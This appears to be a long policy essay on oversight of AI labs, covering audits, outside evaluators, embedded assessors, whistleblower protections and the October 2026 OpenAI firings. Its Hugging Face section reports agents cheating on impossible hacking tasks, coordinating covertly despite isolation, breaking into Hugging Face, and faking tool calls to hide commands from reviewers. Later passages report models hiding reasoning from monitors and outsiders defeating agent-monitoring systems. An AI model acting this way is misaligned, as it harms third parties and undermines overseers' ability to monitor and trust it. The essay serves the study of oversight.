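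Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better financial performance and fraud prevention. Well-run companies may simply be more likely to invest in good auditors, so these links are weak evidence that auditors cause the improvement. There is no comparable research on AI labs, none of which seemed to have an internal audit function when he wrote.

### What outsiders add

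OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives three reasons for inviting outside assessors: to validate the company's safety claims, to protect against blind spots and to increase transparency. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done some work toward each of these goals.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic's employees could have made the same criticisms, but outsiders can publish them much more easily.

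Outsiders have also found vulnerabilities in systems that labs were relying on. METR lists two exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which people spent three weeks trying to defeat the lab's internal system for monitoring its agents. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities.

Outside evaluators usually lack control over their own work. They see only what the lab shows them, for as long as it lets them, and they cannot delay a release. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its launch. OpenAI gave it fairly generous access, providing both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, as well as the model's unedited chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. When a report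 written on those terms is mild, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators found few problems or the company kept some out of the report. METR disclosed the terms at the top of its post, so readers could take them into account.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The fullest outside investigation of a lab so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

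Perhaps 30–40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible, which its developers did not intend, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already figured out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running that check, so they could apparently have received full marks without attacking anyone.

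These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and joined them under contract. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29 and began a two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

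The extra visits improved the evidence. At first the three worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To see what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have based their conclusions on about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually read.

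They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

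Agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, and they acknowledged that better fakes would have been harder to find.

The seven questions were mostly about what the agents did and why. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to the package store, and on July 4 their traffic crashed it. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations and wiped the store on July 6. It approved a restart on July 7, and the message board that led to the attack appeared a day later. Whoever approved the restart may have had good grounds for thinking that OpenAI had fixed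 the problem. An internal auditor would want to know who that person was, what the security team had told them, and whether anybody had objected, but the outside investigators had no mandate to ask these questions.

OpenAI could remove anything from the outside investigators' report that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, and checking its claims was not part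 of their job.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst misbehaviour by major developers' agents. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Wijk and colleagues could do neither with the most important model. According to the article, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by these developers' agents, including escapes from tests and made-up results.

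### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation and has continuing, employee-like access to a lab to check its safety work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have done this quite differently.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
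| METR at Anthropic (six researchers) | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot block a report, but can ask for cuts in a few defined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI picks the staff they speak to | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable |
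| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Anthropic's terms. Anthropic may redact, among other things, customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe the redactions and comment on whether they were justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval, while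 those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16. thezvi calls the four organisations credible partners but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge, because these are short pilots without access to OpenAI's internal chat system, Slack. METR's first task covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October called the terms a retreat from the pledge.

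Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks by employees who misunderstood a project, but it also lets the company withhold embarrassing facts. Apollo can tell its readers when OpenAI declines to attest, and a refusal is informative if readers know what Apollo wanted to confirm. The rule would therefore work better if Apollo published its questions before it started.

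By December, most of this work had yet to be done. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had done similar reviews before anyone promised embedded access. At OpenAI, the scope of METR's second assessment had not been agreed, and Transluce hoped to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. Apollo announced its project without giving a start date, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report.

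As thezvi notes, none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the central task of internal audit. Schuett would also have internal audit coordinate a company's different assessors, so that someone notices when they all miss the same question.

### Who should pay the auditor

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years.

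About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, independent engineers measured emissions again at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks indicated that 59% did. Reported readings clustered just under the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a plant from the median to cleaner than 58% of the others. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

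This is strong evidence that honest auditing depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. The plants got all the changes together, so the evidence cannot show which mattered most.

It's less clear how much of this carries over to AI labs. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions a week later and expect a similar number, but two competent teams testing Heron for hacking ability can get different scores because they wrote different prompts. A back-check would therefore punish some honest evaluators. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a regulator with the power to close them. With a handful of labs and not many more qualified evaluators, random assignment would achieve little and would lose the knowledge a team builds up about one lab's systems.

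Central payment looks easier to copy. Labs could pay into a common fund according to their size, and a body they do not control could use the fund to hire the evaluators. Back-checks would work for facts that leave a record, such as whether a required test took place and when the results arrived.

Current arrangements fall well short of this. Before METR got its access, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists Anthropic's own criteria for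 independence, which include holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it. Accenture's contract seems to conflict with these criteria, unless Anthropic applies them only to its top tier. Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar question about independence, since thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

METR takes no payment from labs for its assessments, although it accepts free credits. In six months of 2026 it received commitments of about $71 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit but only about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations can support a few organisations, but probably not an inspection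 system for the whole industry.

### Goodwill, secrecy and scarce expertise

An evaluator who takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for access. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the project and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim. In the Hugging Face work, Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future. They said this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions.

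An evaluator can decide to soften a finding for entirely public-spirited reasons, without any threat from the lab. Suppose that publishing a harsh finding carries a 30% chance that the lab will not invite her back. If invited back, she expects to do five more reviews there, each with a 20% chance of uncovering a serious problem. Publishing therefore means giving up 0.3 future discoveries on average. If the current finding seems minor, softening it looks like the responsible choice. She may make the same calculation every year.

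The arrangements at both labs are voluntary. OpenAI's pilots are narrow in scope and mostly short, and the company can let them lapse. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports, but no law requires it to keep working with METR. To reassure people, a lab could commit to a fixed term of several years and promise to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early.

Labs have reason to worry about secrecy, because a rival or a foreign government would like to see what an embedded evaluator sees, and evaluators are small organisations. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to require evaluators to work on the lab's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*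 also provides for a secure on-site environment. When evaluators work in such an environment, security is a weaker reason to limit which documents they can read or whom they can talk to.

Expertise is harder to supply. METR is working at both companies, so a gap in its knowledge could cause it to miss the same danger at both. Labs also hire from the small group of people qualified to check them, which gives an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI a reason to be agreeable. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, the latter presumably requiring assessors to wait before moving between evaluating labs and working for them. A waiting period helps reduce this conflict of interest but makes it harder to recruit evaluators.

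### What laws and the White House accord require

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord.

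According to CNBC, the accord encourages companies to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company does what it promised. A lab could satisfy that wording for years with evaluators alone, without anyone from outside comparing its release decisions with its safety framework. The board committee could prevent this by hiring an auditor itself, which would also keep executives from choosing who checks them.

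State legislators have also taken up the subject, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with its 2026 laws on AI auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests checking who selects the auditor under any such law, who pays, and whether anyone repeats part of the work. A law that requires an annual audit but lets the lab choose a lenient auditor would recreate the system that missed most of the polluting plants. California's earlier law, SB-53, does not require audits. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a developer that barely uses them can comply by saying so.

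Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must generally have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company that searches properly and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without them. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage reduces the scrutiny labs face. Regulators could pay to train more evaluators.

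None of these arrangements gives outsiders a right to investigate after something has gone wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The agency can demand records and testimony, and it does not need an airline to approve its questions. The commenter proposed that Congress or the states require such access for incidents above a set severity if labs will not grant it voluntarily. An investigator with those powers could have asked OpenAI who approved the restart on July 7.

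## How staff raise concerns and what happens to them

Someone at OpenAI presumably knows who approved the restart on July 7, but an investigator without legal powers has to hope an employee will volunteer the name. Employees often see a problem before the board or any regulator does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it.

### What each route costs

Suppose an internal evaluator believes that the lab is about to release Heron even though its hacking tests were too short. Her least risky option is to tell her manager, which could lead to an awkward conversation. A formal internal report creates a record that somebody has to answer. Even if she files it anonymously, colleagues may still work out who she is, because perhaps only four people know about the tests. Going to the board means bypassing the chief executive.

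Her other options are outside the company. A regulator may be able to demand documents, and the law may protect her if she reports to one. An outside expert can tell her whether her worry is sound, but she may have to reveal confidential information to get an answer, and the law rarely protects her if she does. A journalist can make her concern public, though the lab will probably treat the leak as grounds for dismissal. If she resigns, she will certainly lose her salary, her unvested shares and her access to Heron. Options with worse consequences for her don't always work better. Her manager, unlike a journalist, could add a week of testing that same afternoon.

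In a simple model, she speaks if pB > rL, where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is how much that change is worth to her, r is the chance of retaliation and L is her loss if it happens. With illustrative values of 0.1 for p, 5 for B, 0.3 for r and 3 for L, her expected benefit from speaking is 0.5 and her expected loss is 0.9, so she stays silent. If r falls to 0.1, the expected loss drops to 0.3 and she speaks.

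Her decision depends on what she believes p and r to be. Staff will stay silent even at a lab that never retaliates if they think it does. B is also the value she herself assigns, so she may stay silent about a danger that would matter enormously to the public.

When more people know about a problem, it can be less likely that anyone reports it. If r is still 0.1, an evaluator who alone knew about the short tests would report them. But if n people know, and one report is as effective as several, each would prefer that somebody else took the risk. If they all reason alike, each stays silent with the probability q that makes speaking and waiting equally attractive, so 0.5 × qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3. The chance that nobody reports the problem is then 36% with two people and 57% with ten. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. The effect may be weaker at a lab,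 because real colleagues talk to each other and a second report makes the first more believable. It is still a good reason to give one named person the duty to report a skipped test.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk.

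The news site Vox reported the terms that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take them. OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released most former staff from the promise.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they cover illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

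The signatories asked labs to drop agreements that ban criticism, tolerate open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked labs not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should still protect trade secrets. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that year about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, according to his office's release *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

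In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy lets staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and provides a route to the board for complaints about that officer. In the same policy, Anthropic promises that no agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

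These policies lower L and may lower r, but a ban on retaliation helps only if people can tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that everyone still at the company notices such a firing, and almost nobody can prove it was retaliation.

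### The October 2026 firings

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining the company (rejoining, in Wang's case), they started a paper arguing that labs should preserve the ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought. In the summer of 2026 they worried about new designs that might make models more capable but have them write down less of their reasoning.

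The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

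Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. He talked with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he shared the worry that labs might race to build models nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

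According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as October 1.

Each researcher reports a different reason for the dismissal.

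| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
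| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Wang says the executive's emails appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

OpenAI's public explanation is less specific. In an October 9 note that The Indian Express reprinted, its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, according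 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over METR, but Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Wang says the reason was the inbox, but a spokeswoman told the Journal the company had no problem with the access itself. She also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI may have evidence that would resolve the contradictions, but it has not published any.

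On October 8 the researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and to two advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise of embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules for these conversations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

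OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. As thezvi notes, the company would have expressed support for these proposals whether or not it was sincere. Its later actions are better evidence. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, so it did not use the firings to drop METR, as the researchers had feared. However, the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

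Outsiders still do not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or whether any director reviewed the dismissals beforehand. All three researchers deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and that nobody at OpenAI asked them about a rumour involving a shared board-level memo.

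Many outsiders believe the researchers. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the grounds looked like a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. An earlier firing adds to the suspicion. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking a security warning to the board.

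A company that punished only real violations might still fire many of its critics. Staff who work closely with outsiders have more chances to break a confidentiality rule, and at OpenAI they were often the people who argued loudly for safety. One leak inquiry can also uncover different violations by different people. OpenAI had tolerated public criticism from Korbak, who not long before had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

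Balesni himself has offered an innocent explanation, saying part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The public evidence is not enough to establish whether OpenAI punished a real breach, silenced critics or made a mistake.

The firings can silence other staff whichever explanation is right. An employee who put her chance of retaliation at 10% would have spoken under the earlier numbers. If the news raises her estimate to 20%, her expected loss from speaking rises to 0.6, more than the 0.5 that speaking is worth to her. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, but one would expect this effect when people see a dismissal and have to guess the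 reason. Embedded evaluators rely on employees talking to them, so they would lose information too.

### Company secrets and outside advice

OpenAI has good reason to guard its designs from rivals and foreign governments. The Free Press Journal reported that authorities had recently arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room.

Secrecy can also help safety. If other labs hear that a less readable design makes models more powerful, they may adopt it too. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information had undermined their attempt to get labs to agree on limits.

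But safety staff need outside advice. Few people understand these risks, many of them work outside the lab, and no lab can negotiate an industry-wide limit without talking to others. In this case, the confidential information was partly what made the risk concerning, because the researchers' main concern was how future models might be built. A rule that lets staff discuss anything except model design would have stopped Balesni from explaining the problem in any detail.

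Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, which include model architectures because it considers them likely to leak. The rule is clear, and staff know what they risk by breaking it, but METR could miss a danger that comes from the architecture. A lab could reduce this problem by letting staff describe a design's effect on safety, such as how much of the model's reasoning stays readable, without saying how the design works. An evaluator who needs the details could read them on the lab's own machines under a confidentiality agreement.

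Other written rules would have prevented much of the dispute over what the three researchers were allowed to do. A lab could name a person who must decide within two working days whether an employee may share a document. Written approval would protect the employee from punishment for sharing it. Balesni says he had permission and removed sensitive details from his materials, and written approval would have made this easy to check.

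Labs should also specify which messaging tools staff may use. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they limit the damage if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy evidence that could show an employee did nothing wrong. If many innocent people use them, missing messages are weak evidence of wrongdoing, but an investigator may still find them suspicious. A channel that keeps records would protect honest staff as well as the company.

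Employees will be less frank about their bosses on a channel their bosses can read. A lab therefore also needs a confidential route for staff to send complaints about the company to its evaluators, and should tell staff which information they may share that way. When something happens before there are rules for it, as in the Hugging Face investigation, a new rule should apply only to what people do after reading it.

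Dismissals need a procedure too. A lab could give the employee the allegations in writing and a chance to answer them, and require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. A company that suspects a continuing leak may not want to wait for approval, but it could cut off the person's access at once and keep paying them until the committee decides. The rule might tempt a poor performer to file a concern for protection, but the committee could check whether the performance problem began before the concern was filed.

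### Petitions, resignations and anonymous sources

Staff can lower the risk of raising concerns by doing it together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined "pacing" in this sense, later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed.

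A company can't easily fire 394 people. Even if it singled out ten of them, each signatory's risk would be about 2.5%, and with L at 3 the expected loss would be only 0.08. A large group probably also has a better chance of changing a decision. The people who sign first still take a bigger risk, because they don't know whether anyone will follow. Organisers can avoid this by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed.

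A petition works best for a broad demand that many people already share. It is much less useful to an evaluator who knows that somebody shortened Heron's tests, since few colleagues could vouch for her claim. Collective pressure also doesn't always lead to more caution. OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to bring Altman back.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, acted alone when he resigned publicly in September 2026. He resigned partly because the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shaken him days earlier.

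A resignation can persuade people who would ignore a memo. Someone who quits over a concern gives up a well-paid job, so outsiders have reason to think the concern is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon after Coxon left, and senators were already negotiating over a bill that would require developers to show that they take reasonable precautions. Coxon's warning probably contributed, though METR's report and the July letter make it hard to tell how much.

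Resignations also change who remains. If ten of a lab's 20 evaluators are seriously worried about its models and five of them quit, the worried share falls from 50% to 33%. The lab may then agree more easily on a release, even though it is no safer. Wiblin nevertheless wants staff to object loudly and sometimes quit, because labs compete for talent and fear that employees will conclude their lab is doing wrong.

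In late November, Axios reported on warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the article, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, people reportedly found the systems difficult or impossible to control.

Some employees wanted to stop training new models. According to Business Standard, others questioned whether labs should train more capable models before better safety methods exist.

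In their quoted replies, neither company disputed the claims about hidden reasoning. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both statements suggest that management shares some of the staff's worries. The two sides may disagree mostly about how much to give up in response, and neither company said in its reply what finding would make it stop training.

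Anonymous sources face less risk of retaliation, but readers cannot tell how senior they are or whether they saw the tests themselves. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so two dozen sources at two companies may not be typical. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. Many of them would probably want better legal protection before speaking publicly.

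### What the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of danger or wrongdoing for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, gives this protection to employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include an internal evaluator, but it might not include an engineer on the launch team who notices that Heron writes better attack code. However, an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities or to a manager.

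SB-53 protects an employee's report if the employee reasonably believes either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB-53. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues object that this bar is too high. An employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met it.

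The protection for reporting violations may be more useful, because SB-53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If Heron's evaluator knows that the lab skipped a test its framework requires, she can report that without proving that anyone might die. Vague frameworks weaken this protection. If a framework says only that the lab "may consider" a test, skipping the test is unlikely to count as a violation.

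Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Heron's board would therefore learn of a complaint even if the chief executive didn't want it to. But a release six weeks away could happen before the next quarterly update, so a board could ask to see urgent reports at once.

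Under SB-53, if an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. That would force a lab to produce the kind of evidence that OpenAI has so far kept private. Korbak's and Balesni's warnings inside OpenAI might count as protected disclosures if they met the law's threshold. Their conversations with Greenblatt probably would not, because the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

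| | California's SB-53 | Federal bill (not yet law) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects it covers | Catastrophic risk or a breach of SB-53 | Substantial and specific danger, security vulnerabilities, or a breach of federal law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Reports inside the company | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Reports to authorities | Protected | Protected, including to Congress | Protected |
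| Talking to outside experts | Not protected | Not protected | Generally not protected |
| Talking to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger |

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a tool that accepts anonymous reports. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, a rushed evaluation could be a breach. But most safety staff work in California, where the directive probably does little for someone a lab fires. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law protects employees who report dangers to health or safety.

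The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI. Senator Grassley introduced a bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. The bill would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far and note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades.

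Under the bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), an employee who won her case could get her job back with double her lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, where the public seldom learns what happened.

The bill has support from both parties and at least 22 advocacy groups, but it has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate faster by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

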